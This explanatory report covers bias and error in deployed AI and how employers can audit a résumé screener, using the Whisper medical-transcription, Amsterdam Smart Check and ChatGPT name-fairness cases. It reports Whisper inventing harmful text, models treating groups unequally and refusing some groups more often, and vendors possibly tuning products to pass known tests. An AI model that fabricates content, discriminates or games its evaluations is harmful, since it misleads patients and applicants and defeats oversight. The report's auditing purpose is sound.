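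"Careless Whisper: Speech-to-Text Hallucination Harms" reports confirmed cases of Whisper inventing text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. About 38% of the affected transcripts included harmful inventions, such as violence or a made-up illness. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that he had "killed a number of people". The rate of invention was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, probably because Whisper tends to invent text during pauses. On average, 41% of a recording by a speaker with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% for the other speakers.

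By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text. Nine of the 12 were of speakers with aphasia.

These were research recordings, so they don't show how often a product in use makes the same mistake. *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press investigation, describes one such product, made by the company Nabla, which had fine-tuned Whisper on medical language to write up conversations between doctors and patients. (Schellmann was also one of Koenecke's co-authors.) More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains".

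A rate of 1.4% sounds low, but the recordings averaged only 10 seconds. If a 15-minute appointment consisted of 90 such stretches, each with an independent 1.4% chance of an invention, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.986⁹⁰ ≈ 0.72

Fine-tuning and OpenAI's update may have lowered the rate in Nabla's product a good deal, so this is not an estimate for that product. It does help explain why people who work with long recordings gave Burke and Schellmann much higher figures. One researcher had found invented text in eight of every ten public-meeting transcripts he inspected.

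Nobody can now check most of Nabla's transcripts, because the company erased the audio for what it called data safety reasons. Nabla told Healthcare IT News that it detected wrong text from clinicians' edits and comments (*OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*). That method finds only the mistakes clinicians notice, and a plausible but invented symptom is easy to miss. Using it to learn about errors for patients with aphasia would also require separating their records from the rest.

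The most recent comparison of speakers, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, covers six commercial services but uses transcripts from October 2023, before OpenAI's update. The researchers measured accuracy with the industry's standard score:

word error rate = (wrong words + added words + missing words) ÷ words actually spoken

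The rate was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia on every service. Only Whisper produced confirmed inventions, and 53 of the 56 were in recordings of speakers with aphasia. The raw count exaggerates the difference because the sample contained many more recordings of these speakers, but confirmed inventions still appeared in about 1.2% of their recordings and 0.2% of the others. Both percentages are minimums, because the researchers checked only some of the transcripts by hand.

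The standard score, word error rate, can hide this fault. If all recordings were equally long and Whisper added enough invented text to double the length of 1% of the transcripts, the overall rate would rise by only one percentage point, the same as if it had got one more word in every hundred wrong. A hospital that compared services on this score alone could easily miss the invented text, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Averages for all speakers with aphasia also hide differences. Whisper ranked third of the six services for people with one of the mildest forms but last for those with the most severe.

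Tests from 2026 show that the fault persists in versions of Whisper that people can still download. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues played recordings without speech to the large-v3 version, and it wrote text for 87% of them. Adjusting the model's internal signals cut this to 27%. Testing with such recordings isolates the fault but doesn't measure how often it affects patients. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) adds that developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts, so the fault may spread to products that don't contain Whisper.

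A vendor could have found this problem before launch. Koenecke and colleagues needed only public access to the model, suitable recordings and a second run. If the screener in the running example reads transcripts of video interviews, the employer should run a similar test that includes applicants who pause often. To learn how often the problem occurs in use, it would also have to keep some of the audio, with the speakers' permission.

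### A welfare model that changed direction

In Amsterdam, testing before launch did find a bias, but the correction did not last. In 2021, the city began work on Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for staff to investigate for possible fraud or error. It had good reason to be careful. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that another Dutch algorithm had led to false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of families, and that the resulting scandal had brought down the national government.

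According to an entry on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website, the city trained Smart Check on its own past records, using 15 pieces of information about each application. The city analysed the model for bias by age, country of birth, nationality and other characteristics. Because the city built the model for this one task, the case is an example of a change between testing and use, not of a bias inherited from a pretrained model.

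The first version of Smart Check was biased, so Amsterdam revised it and then tried it on live applications. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the reporting project says that some biases "remained" in the pilot, including one against women, which suggests that this bias had survived the revision. But *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentary by Mark and therefore a weaker source, reports that the model unfairly targeted migrants and men at first, and Dutch nationals and women later. If so, the bias against women was new. The city concluded that Smart Check was neither fair nor effective and abandoned it.

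The correction may itself have contributed. The city had reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others so that the model would treat groups more evenly. Weights that suit past applicants may not suit new ones, particularly if the mix of people has changed. Past records also reflect what staff chose to look into, so they are an imperfect guide to which applications deserved investigation.

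More tests on old records might not have revealed the new pattern. The city could have had the model score incoming applications for a few months without showing staff the results. This would have shown which groups the model flagged, at no risk to applicants. But someone would still have had to investigate the applications to learn which flags were wrong. In effect, the pilot tested this, and because of its results the city did not use a biased model on everyone.

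The public knows about this mostly because of a records request. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city gave reporters several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

### ChatGPT and the user's name

A chatbot can be biased against the person using it as well as against people it judges. OpenAI's study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) examined whether ChatGPT answered differently depending on the user's name, which the product can store and use in later conversations. The researchers took 1.1 million English messages that ChatGPT's paying customers had sent, mostly in late 2023. They then had six of the company's models generate new answers to real messages like these, as if the user had a different name.

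To protect privacy, the company removed personal details and then had another model, GPT-4o, read and compare the answers. Researchers saw only totals and short, general descriptions. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o assessed whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Its input didn't show which answer had gone with which name.

Because a chatbot's answers vary anyway, some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. Suppose a student asks for project ideas, and the model suggests teaching half the time and engineering half the time, whatever the name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman would get teaching and the man engineering, but the opposite would happen equally often. The researchers therefore calculated:

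net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

In this example, the net rate is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% for every model on a random sample of messages. It was highest when users asked for a story, and exceeded 2% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. For the other models, it stayed below 1% on all 66 tasks. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race.

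The rates also depended on how ChatGPT got the user's name. Users could write it in a profile, or ChatGPT could remember it from an earlier conversation. Across tasks, GPT-4o mini's rates were roughly twice as high when the name came from memory. A test that used only the profile would have identified the tasks of concern but underestimated the bias in them.

The gender results are more reliable than the race results. On public conversations, GPT-4o's verdicts correlated with people's average ratings at 0.86 for gender, but at only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names. The study also changed only the name, so it could not detect bias against a user's dialect or poor English. All six models are now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to today's ChatGPT.

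OpenAI could run most of this study before releasing a new model, because it has messages from the previous one. Outsiders can't repeat the study in full because they have no access to the private conversations or to the versions of the models from before the last stage of training. The researchers found those versions to be about 3 to 12 times more biased. OpenAI published the instructions that pass a profile to the model, so others can try the method on public conversations, but they could not exactly reproduce the memory feature. An employer, like OpenAI, has records that outsiders lack, so it can replay last year's applications through a new screener with the names changed.

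### Why there are so few measurements

Organisations often lack the data they need to check for bias. In the pymetrics case, each employer decided whether the vendor could ask applicants about their race. Of 1,746 positions, only 772 had enough Black applicants who reported their race for the researchers to calculate a ratio. Other organisations don't check. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam said it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

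When records exist, they are usually private, sometimes for good reasons. Patients don't want strangers listening to their appointments, and ChatGPT's users don't expect researchers to read their conversations. Outsiders have to file a records request, as in Amsterdam, or rely on a company's goodwill. Pymetrics gave researchers access under a confidentiality agreement and had no power to veto their findings. Bommasani and colleagues worry that other vendors will see those findings and refuse to give similar access.

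This also makes it hard to judge how typical the known cases are. Companies that open their records may be more careful than the rest, while journalists tend to pursue systems they already suspect.

The people affected can rarely supply the missing evidence themselves. Applicants don't see other people's scores, and a patient may never read the transcript of her appointment. Someone turned down for ten jobs can't tell whether ten employers judged her separately or one vendor's software rejected her all ten times. Bommasani and colleagues could tell only because pymetrics had given each applicant an identification number that stayed the same across employers.

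## How can a deployer test an application for bias?

An employer can test its résumé screener in ways a rejected applicant cannot. It can submit invented résumés, rerun last year's applications and compare the results by group. The most informative check before launch is a paired test of the finished product, with the prompt, documents and cutoff that real applicants will face. After launch, the employer also has to track the screener's decisions, because the applicants, recruiters and software can all change. A hospital or dispatch centre could follow much the same steps.

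### Name the decision and test that decision

The employer should first write down what the screener decides, about whom, and what happens next. For example, it could write that the screener scores everyone who applies for office and warehouse jobs, and that recruiters read only applications scoring 70 or more. The tester then knows which outcome to compare and whose applications to include, but couldn't work out either from a vague description such as "the screener supports recruitment."

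The exact task matters because a model can look fair on one task and biased on another. Lum and colleagues use the term "trick tests" for short, artificial exercises designed to provoke a biased answer. In one, researchers give the model a phrase such as "accountant is" and compare the probabilities of male and female words coming next. Lum and colleagues contrast these with tests of realistic use, where the model does something people ask of it in practice and a bias could do harm. In their examples, the model writes bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a certain job, sketches of imaginary customers, and exercises for people learning English.

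Lum and colleagues found that using trick tests to choose the least biased model worked no better than chance. Results from the realistic tasks also disagreed with one another, so a vendor can't solve the problem by replacing a trick test with a realistic test of a different task. The study covered only gender and occupation, in models that are now old, using prompts the researchers wrote rather than collected from users. Still, it gives good reason to test a screening application on the screening it will actually do.

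Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, showed how much the format of a text alone can affect the result of a bias test. They had a small Qwen model write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four formats, and counted the texts that contained stereotypical keywords. For the group with the highest rate, these made up 23% of stories, 13% of notes on workplace incidents, 6.5% of descriptions of job applicants and 4% of personnel memos. An auditor who flagged anything over 5% would pass the model on memos and fail it on the other three formats. Keyword counts are a crude measure, and the 5% threshold measures how often stereotypes appear, not whether one group gets more of them than another.

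### Choose the groups and the harm

The groups should include those the law protects and any others common among the employer's applicants, such as people who write English as a second language. They should also include some combinations of these groups. Suppose a screener passes 60% of Black men and White women but only 40% of Black women and White men. If the four groups are equally large, a test of race alone or gender alone would not detect the disparity, because the pass rate would be 50% for Black applicants, White applicants, men and women.

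Researchers call this pattern fairness gerrymandering. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) asked six models questions about people described by race and either gender or economic status. When the text contained the answer, the models answered questions about race and economic status more accurately if the answer fitted a stereotype, but five of the six answered questions about race and gender more accurately if it contradicted one. A tester therefore can't assume that a bias found for one combination of attributes will have the same direction for another.

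Testing every combination also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an employer makes ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, and the screener treats everyone equally, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. It is better to choose a few main comparisons beforehand and run a second test if any other comparison gives a surprising result.

The choice of harm determines the measure. If the employer is concerned about who gets an interview, it can use the selection rate ratio, the group's pass rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If it is concerned about losing good applicants from one group, it needs the gap in true positive rates:

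true positive rate = qualified people who pass ÷ all qualified people

true positive rate gap = rate for group A − rate for group B

For two versions of the same résumé, with names that suggest group A or group B, the measure is:

paired difference = (pairs where only version A passes − pairs where only version B passes) ÷ all pairs

Of the three measures, only the paired difference isolates the effect of the name.

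### Equal selection rates and equal error rates can conflict

Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 60 are qualified in group A but only 40 in group B. These shares are the base rates. The screener makes mistakes equally often in both groups, passing 90% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who pass | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 |
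| Unqualified applicants who pass | 4 of 40 | 6 of 60 |
| All applicants who pass | 58 of 100 | 42 of 100 |

The selection rate ratio is 42 ÷ 58 = 0.72, which is below the 0.8 warning line even though the error rates are identical. The reason is that a group's selection rate depends on its base rate:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people who pass. If both groups have the same error rates, subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives:

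gap in selection rates = (base rate of A − base rate of B) × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Here that is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the screener is useless because it passes unqualified people as often as qualified ones.

If the law allowed it, the employer could use a separate cutoff for each group so that 50 people pass from each. Those who pass might include 48 of the 60 qualified people in group A (80%) and 2 unqualified people, compared with 38 of the 40 qualified people in group B (95%) and 12 unqualified people. The selection rates would then be equal, but a qualified person in group A would be 15 percentage points less likely to pass than one in group B.

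Which measure deserves more weight depends partly on where the label "qualified" comes from. If it comes from past hiring decisions, group B's lower base rate may reflect old discrimination, and equal error rates would carry that discrimination forward. If it means holding a licence that the job requires, the difference in base rates is harder to dismiss. Calculation can't settle which measure to use, so the employer should decide before the test which one will determine whether to launch, and then calculate both. Paired tests avoid the conflict because both copies of a résumé have the same qualifications.

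### Set the result that stops the launch, and the size of the test

An employer that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can nearly always find one the screener passes. Vladimirova and colleagues recommend fixing thresholds in advance or at least justifying them. The test also has to be large enough to detect the gap the employer cares about.

Say the screener passes 50% of group A and 47% of group B. If the two groups consist of different people, the number needed in each is:

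(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.47 × 0.53) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,350

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test would falsely flag a screener with no gap one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five.

A paired test needs far fewer cases. Suppose that changing the name alters the verdict in 10% of pairs. The number of pairs needed is:

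[1.96 × √0.10 + 0.84 × √(0.10 − 0.03²)]² ÷ 0.03² ≈ 870

Of 870 pairs, about 87 would show a changed verdict, roughly 57 in favour of group A and 30 in favour of group B. The employer would need 1,740 verdicts instead of 8,700, because pairing cancels out the differences between one applicant and another.

The 10% figure is an assumption, which a pilot with about 100 pairs can replace with an estimate. If changing the name changed 20% of verdicts, the test would need about 1,740 pairs. Verdicts that change at random also count towards this share, so testing an inconsistent screener requires more pairs.

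The calculation is for McNemar's test, which compares how many verdicts changed in each direction. The free program G*Power can do the calculation, as *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains. In simulations reported in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the "exact conditional" version of the test had considerably less power than the basic one, so a tester who uses it will need more pairs.

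Selection rates of 50% and 47% give a ratio of 0.94, which easily passes the 0.8 test. But if 10,000 people applied from each group, 300 fewer people from group B would get an interview. An employer that stops a launch only when the ratio falls below 0.8 tolerates gaps like this one, perhaps without realising it.

A rule that stops the launch only if the test finds a statistically significant difference is also weak, because a careless test is less likely to find one. Suppose the employer runs only 100 pairs, and the name changes ten verdicts, six in favour of group A and four in favour of group B. The difference is 2 percentage points and isn't significant. But its 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −4 to 8 points, so the screener could still be seriously biased.

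A safer rule is to require the whole interval to lie within a limit, such as 3 points in either direction. With 870 pairs, and 47 changes in one direction and 40 in the other, the interval would be about −1.3 to 2.9 points, and the screener would pass. But with 870 pairs, a completely unbiased screener would fail about 40% of the time. It would need nearly 1,200 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing. Most employers could test that many, since each extra pair requires only two more runs of the software.

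### Freeze the configuration

A test result applies to one configuration. Before testing, the employer and the vendor should record the model's exact version, its settings for reasoning and randomness, the full prompt, the documents the screener can look up, the cutoff, and whether the screener scores people one at a time or ranks them. If anyone changes one of these during the test, the results before and after the change apply to different configurations.

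Small changes to a prompt can matter. Companies usually put standing instructions in a system prompt, which users don't normally see and which takes priority over what they type. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models that the user belonged to one of 50 social groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The models then described various groups and ranked cases for help in 40 scenarios, such as loans and disaster relief.

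In five of the six models, the negativity of the descriptions varied more with the user's identity when that identity was given in the system prompt than when it was given in the user's message. Rankings sometimes changed too. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked four candidates for an organ transplant. When the system prompt described the user as Black, the model answered in an imitation of African American English and ranked case C ahead of case B. When the same information was in the user's message, the model answered in standard English and ranked B ahead of C.

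Neumann and colleagues attributed such differences to position, but the wording of the prompts also differed. The system prompt also told the model to answer in a way "that stays true to the nature of this identity", whereas the user's message said only "I am" followed by the group. That extra instruction could explain much of the effect. Either explanation gives an employer reason to retest when someone moves or rewrites part of the prompt.

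Vladimirova and colleagues propose a standard record called a Fairness Card. It would list the system's version and intended use, the groups and harms covered, the test prompts and settings, the measures and thresholds, any corrections, and the plan for monitoring. An employer could ask its vendor for one. They acknowledge that a company could still choose prompts that flatter its system, and that the card makes a test easier to check but does not make the system fair.

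### Run the paired tests through the real workflow

The tester should submit résumés the way applicants do, as files uploaded through the employer's website. Pasting text into the model skips the software that extracts text from the file, and that software may garble an unusual layout or a name with accents. It also skips any filter that rejects applications before they reach the model.

Last year's applications, with identifying details removed, make good test résumés. Many should be close to the cutoff, where a name or description mattered most in the dispatch and hiring experiments. The tester makes two versions of each résumé that differ only in one sign of group membership, such as the name in some pairs and the college or writing style in others. If the screener ranks applicants in batches, the two versions should go into separate batches that are otherwise identical and in the same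 order. Putting both in one batch would make them compete with each other, and no real batch contains the same career twice.

The tester should also submit some résumés several times unchanged, to measure how many verdicts change by chance. Boufaied and colleagues found that this variation differed from model to model, so the tester can't use a figure from another product.

The model may decline to give a score. Vladimirova and colleagues point out that testers often discard refusals as missing data, even though safety systems can refuse more often for some groups than for others. If the vendor's software treats a missing score as zero, it rejects the applicant when the model refuses, so the tester should count the refusal as a rejection.

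An employer with few suitable résumés may have to test with invented ones, and there is evidence that this can work. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) swapped the names of politicians, parties, companies and news sources in real sentences and in sentences written by an AI model, then compared how favourably models treated each name in the two kinds of text. For the base version of Llama 3 70B, the correlations between the two sets of results were between 0.88 and 0.98 across English, Russian and Chinese.

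So invented text can reveal which names a model favours. But a high correlation doesn't mean that the bias was equally large in both kinds of text, and none of the texts were résumés. Elbouanani and colleagues also wrote their sentences so that the correct answer was clear whatever the name, which isn't true of a borderline application. An employer that relies on invented résumés should also test some real ones and check that the results agree.

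### Compare results on real applications

Paired tests can't show how the screener will treat the people who actually apply, who differ in more than their names. To find out, the employer can run the frozen screener on last year's applications, or on new ones for a few weeks while recruiters work as before and don't see the scores. It can then compare groups' selection rates within each type of job, since the pymetrics records showed that combining jobs can hide gaps.

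Bias is harder to detect when a screener has a strict cutoff. If it passes 50% of one group and 40% of the other, a ratio of 0.8, the test needs about 385 people per group to detect the difference. If it passes 10% and 8%, the ratio is the same but the test needs about 3,210 people per group. An employer with fewer applicants can combine data from similar jobs or wait for more applicants, but it shouldn't treat the lack of a significant gap as evidence that the screener is unbiased.

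To compare true positive rates, someone has to judge who was qualified without knowing the applicant's group or score. The reviewers must look at rejected applicants too, and if they read only a sample, the calculation has to allow for that. Suppose 1,000 women apply and the screener passes 100. The reviewers find that 80 of the 100 are qualified. They also read a random 100 of the 900 rejected applications and find 10 qualified women. Each of those 10 stands for nine in the full group, so the estimate is:

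true positive rate = 80 ÷ (80 + 10 × 9) ≈ 47%

Without the multiplication by nine, the answer would be 80 ÷ 90, or 89%, and the screener would look far better than it is. The reviewers may also be biased, so two people should independently judge at least some of the same applications.

### Repeat the tests and monitor live decisions

The employer should repeat the paired tests after any change to the configuration. If it keeps the résumés and automates the comparison, a rerun takes little effort. It should also add new cases from time to time, because a vendor that knows the old ones can adjust the product until it passes them.

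The most relevant recent official document on monitoring after launch is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories, none of them specific to discrimination: whether a system still works as intended, runs reliably, serves its users well, resists attack, complies with the law and benefits people more widely.

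The document mainly lists unsolved problems, and it doesn't specify how often an employer should compare interview rates or what change should cause alarm. Workshop participants complained about the lack of trusted standards and raised the need for "deviation thresholds", limits beyond which someone has to act. One asked how to tell whether certain groups suffer a disproportionate share of harmful incidents. Rao and colleagues also report that the correct answers needed to judge a system's performance often arrive late or never. For example, an employer may wait a year to learn whether a new employee is good at the job.

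Until better guidance exists, an employer has to write its own plan. It can store every score and outcome with the version of the screener used, then compare selection rates each month with those from before the launch. It can also check recruiters' decisions by comparing how often they invite applicants with similar scores from different groups. To get some evidence about the screener's mistakes, it can interview a small random sample of applicants the screener would have rejected. The plan should specify who can suspend the screener and what result would justify it, because a recruitment team with vacancies to fill has little incentive to suspend it.

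Complaints are a poor substitute for these records. Participants in NIST's workshops expected only unhappy people to answer automatic surveys. Complaints may also miss the applicants a screener harms, because its users are recruiters and the applicants may not know it exists.

### What deployers often lack

Many employers don't know which groups their applicants belong to. They can ask applicants to volunteer the information and store it where recruiters can't see it, if the law permits. Some organisations instead estimate race from names and addresses, but errors in the estimates hide bias. Suppose two groups are equally large, and the method puts 20% of each into the wrong one, regardless of who passed. A real gap in selection rates would shrink as follows:

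measured gap = (0.8 − 0.2) × real gap = 0.6 × real gap

A gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 6. Paired tests don't need this information because the tester chooses the names. An employer without it can therefore still do a good deal of testing before launch.

Employers also rarely have access to the model itself, so they usually can't examine its internals, but a paired test only requires submitting résumés and reading the results. The contract should give the employer a test account with the same configuration as the live product and permission to submit thousands of invented applications. Hidden instructions are harder to deal with. According to Neumann and colleagues, developers and later companies in the chain can each add system prompts without seeing what the others wrote, so even an honest vendor may be unable to disclose the full prompt.

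The lack of notice about updates may be the most serious gap, because an update can make a careful test obsolete overnight. Participants in NIST's workshops said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases, and Vladimirova and colleagues concede that a Fairness Card can't fully solve the problem when a provider changes its model without saying so. The employer should ask for advance notice in the contract, but it can also watch for changes itself. If it submits the same 200 résumés every week and the scores move by more than their usual random variation, something has probably changed, and it should rerun the full test.

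### Test the model, the application or the whole chain

In a résumé screener, one program may extract text from the file, a language model may summarise it, another program may fetch the job requirements, and a second model may score the résumé. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), Neumann and Singh call the way the effects of such parts build on one another a "cascade". They argue that most audits examine either the model or the finished application, and so overlook what happens in between.

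| What the test covers | What it can show about the screener | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The pretrained model | Associations that suggest which groups to test first | The effects of the prompt, the documents and the cutoff |
| The finished application | Whether a different name changes who gets an interview | Which part caused the difference |
| The chain of components | Where two versions of a résumé first receive different treatment | Parts that another company controls and keeps hidden |

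Small gaps can add up along a chain. If applicants have to pass four stages in turn, the overall selection rate ratio is the product of the ratios at each stage. Four stages with a ratio of 0.94 each would give:

0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.78

Each stage would look acceptable to the company responsible for it, but the whole process would fall below the 0.8 line.

Parts can also affect each other in less regular ways. In a hypothetical example from Neumann and Singh, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and another model writes a response on that basis. The employee ends up with a formal report on file, although each part did roughly what its makers intended. In a screener, a summary might drop the details of a career break, and the scoring model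 might then count the unexplained gap against the applicant.

Neumann and Singh's paper makes an argument but reports no experiment, and it doesn't measure how often such interactions cause harm. A test of the whole application would detect the combined effect in both examples if it included the right cases. Neumann and Singh accept that such tests can detect these effects, but point out that the tests often can't identify the cause. The tests may also miss a part that runs only under certain conditions, such as a fraud check that examines only applicants with foreign addresses.

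For an employer deciding whether to launch, the application test is therefore the most important one. If it finds a gap, the employer needs the chain test to locate the cause. The vendor is usually best placed to run that test. It can store what each part passes to the next, run both versions of a résumé, and look for the first point where they differ. It can then replace or switch off that part and repeat the test. If two parts produce the gap only in combination, changing either one may remove it, and the vendor will have to choose which to change.

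Tracing is harder when an AI agent decides which tools to use, because two versions of the same résumé may go through different steps. For instance, the agent may look up one applicant online and not the other. That extra search may itself be the unequal treatment, so the vendor should record the steps as well as the scores.

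## Which remedies work once a bias is found?

Once a vendor has traced a gap to part of its screener, the easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate, though this is also one of the least reliable. Editing the model's internal representations has worked much better in experiments, but a vendor can't do this with a closed model. Some remedies also change how many people pass, so the vendor should repeat the whole test afterwards, not just check whether the gap has closed.

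### Telling the model not to discriminate

Early experiments made anti-bias instructions look effective. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, gave Anthropic's Claude 2.0 one-paragraph descriptions of people and asked it yes-or-no questions in 70 scenarios, such as whether to offer someone a job or a loan. They compared each group with 60-year-old white men:

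discrimination score = log odds of "yes" for the group − log odds of "yes" for the comparison men

The odds are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", and a score of 0 means equal treatment. Without special instructions, the model favoured women and non-white people and was less favourable to people over 60. Two instructions worked especially well: stating that discrimination was illegal, and asking the model to imagine a profile with all protected characteristics removed. With these, the average score over seven characteristics was only about 0.15. If the comparison men had a 50% chance of a "yes", the other group would have about a 54% chance. The model's decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with its original ones, so the instructions had not made it answer at random.

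These results already gave some reason to doubt the remedy, because rewriting the questions in a different style, such as a more emotional one, changed the score about as much as switching between instructions did. Karvonen and Marks later tested four instructions, including one from Tamkin and colleagues, with real employers' details. The gaps between groups reached 15 percentage points with some combinations of model, employer and instruction.

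Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested a Japanese instruction telling five models to disregard the name on a résumé and not to infer gender from it. They put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and tested each under 12 men's and 12 women's names. On a 10-point scale, women's names scored 0.162 points higher than men's without the instruction and 0.137 points higher with it, a drop that could easily be due to chance. For Llama 3.3 70B, the preference for women was statistically significant only with the instruction. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

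Other kinds of instruction have had mixed results too. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that adding a statement about diversity and inclusion to prompts did not consistently reduce gender bias in older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) examined screeners' bias towards applicants who expressed trust in AI. Changes to the prompt reduced this bias, but some were unstable or overcorrected. Sivakumar and colleagues' experiments had also overcorrected, producing reversed stereotypes.

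Adding an instruction takes almost no effort, so a vendor may as well try one. But the vendor should count it as a remedy only if the screener then passes a test that uses the employer's own details, and should repeat the test for each new employer.

### Changing the fine-tuning data

A vendor that fine-tunes its model can change the examples it uses. The most encouraging evidence for this remedy comes from image models. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) fine-tuned models to recognise features of celebrities' faces, such as bags under the eyes. They confirmed that bias can carry over from pretraining. For 4 of 11 features, a model pretrained to tell men from women was more biased after fine-tuning than models pretrained on other features. The choice of pretrained model stopped mattering with enough fine-tuning images, about 512 for earrings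 and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

They then tried to correct the bias with only 1,024 images. In the test data, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, so a model could learn to use gender as a shortcut. The researchers varied this share in the fine-tuning data but kept the test data the same. They measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random face with the feature above a random face without it. The gap below is the false alarm rate for women minus the rate for men, in percentage points.

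| Women's share of the fine-tuning faces with the feature | AUC | False alarm gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test data | 0.88 | −46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −5 |

Moving from 20% to 30% therefore removed about two-fifths of the gap without measurably reducing accuracy. Collecting the extra images would cost money. Giving more weight to existing images was cheaper but less effective, narrowing the gap from −45 to −34 points at 30%.

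A similar change helped with objects that looked unlike those in the pretraining data. The researchers took a model pretrained mostly on pictures from richer countries and fine-tuned it on 128 images of household objects. When 20% of those images came from a geographically diverse collection instead of 10%, the model's accuracy on that collection rose from 8.4% to 21.7%. That was higher than the 13.1% reached by a model with more diverse pretraining, though all three figures are low.

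In text, by contrast, Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, but the gaps hardly changed. They suggested that resampling changes how often words occur together but not the sentences around them. For example, half of the surgeons in the balanced data may be women, but a classifier may still recognise the men as surgeons more easily if their biographies describe operations more directly. In the face experiment, the shortcut was simpler, and changing the mix of pictures weakened it directly.

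Wang and Russakovsky tried 11 mixes to find one that worked, and they measured false alarms. Steed and colleagues aimed for equal numbers and measured missed occupations. The studies also used different models and dataset sizes, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

Résumés are more like biographies than photographs, so a vendor shouldn't expect to fix its screener by including equal numbers of men and women in the fine-tuning data. It could instead train models on several versions of the data and choose between them with paired tests. The best model may have won by luck, so the vendor would need enough spare data to test it again. Wang and Russakovsky retrained all of their models' weights, and a vendor that saves money by training only some of them may remove less of the bias.

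### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks tried to stop their models from using race and gender at all. As a language model reads, each of its layers turns the text into activations, long lists of numbers that represent what the model has worked out so far. The researchers edited these in four steps, shown here for race:

1. They gave the model short invented descriptions of Black and White people and averaged its activations for each group.
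2. They subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction along which the model's activations differ by race. They adjusted it for how much each number normally varies and set its length to 1.
3. They measured each group's average position along this direction and took the midpoint.
4. When the model read a real résumé, they moved every activation to that midpoint, at every layer and for every piece of text.

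In symbols, if v is an activation, u is the race direction and b is the midpoint, the edited activation is:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the race direction. Suppose the average positions are 4 for one group and 2 for the other, so the midpoint is 3. The edit moves activations at 3.8 and 2.1 to 3. It leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, ideally including information about the applicant's skills. The researchers did the same for gender.

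Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on four models with public weights. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even with the employer details that had made the instructions fail. They found the directions using invented paragraphs, many of which had nothing to do with hiring, yet the edit worked on real résumés, including when a college was the only sign of race. An earlier attempt by other researchers, which Karvonen and Marks cite, had roughly halved bias but worked poorly when the prompt changed.

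The researchers measured side effects by giving the models MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. They also recorded the share of candidates each model accepted when the prompt included Meta's details.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
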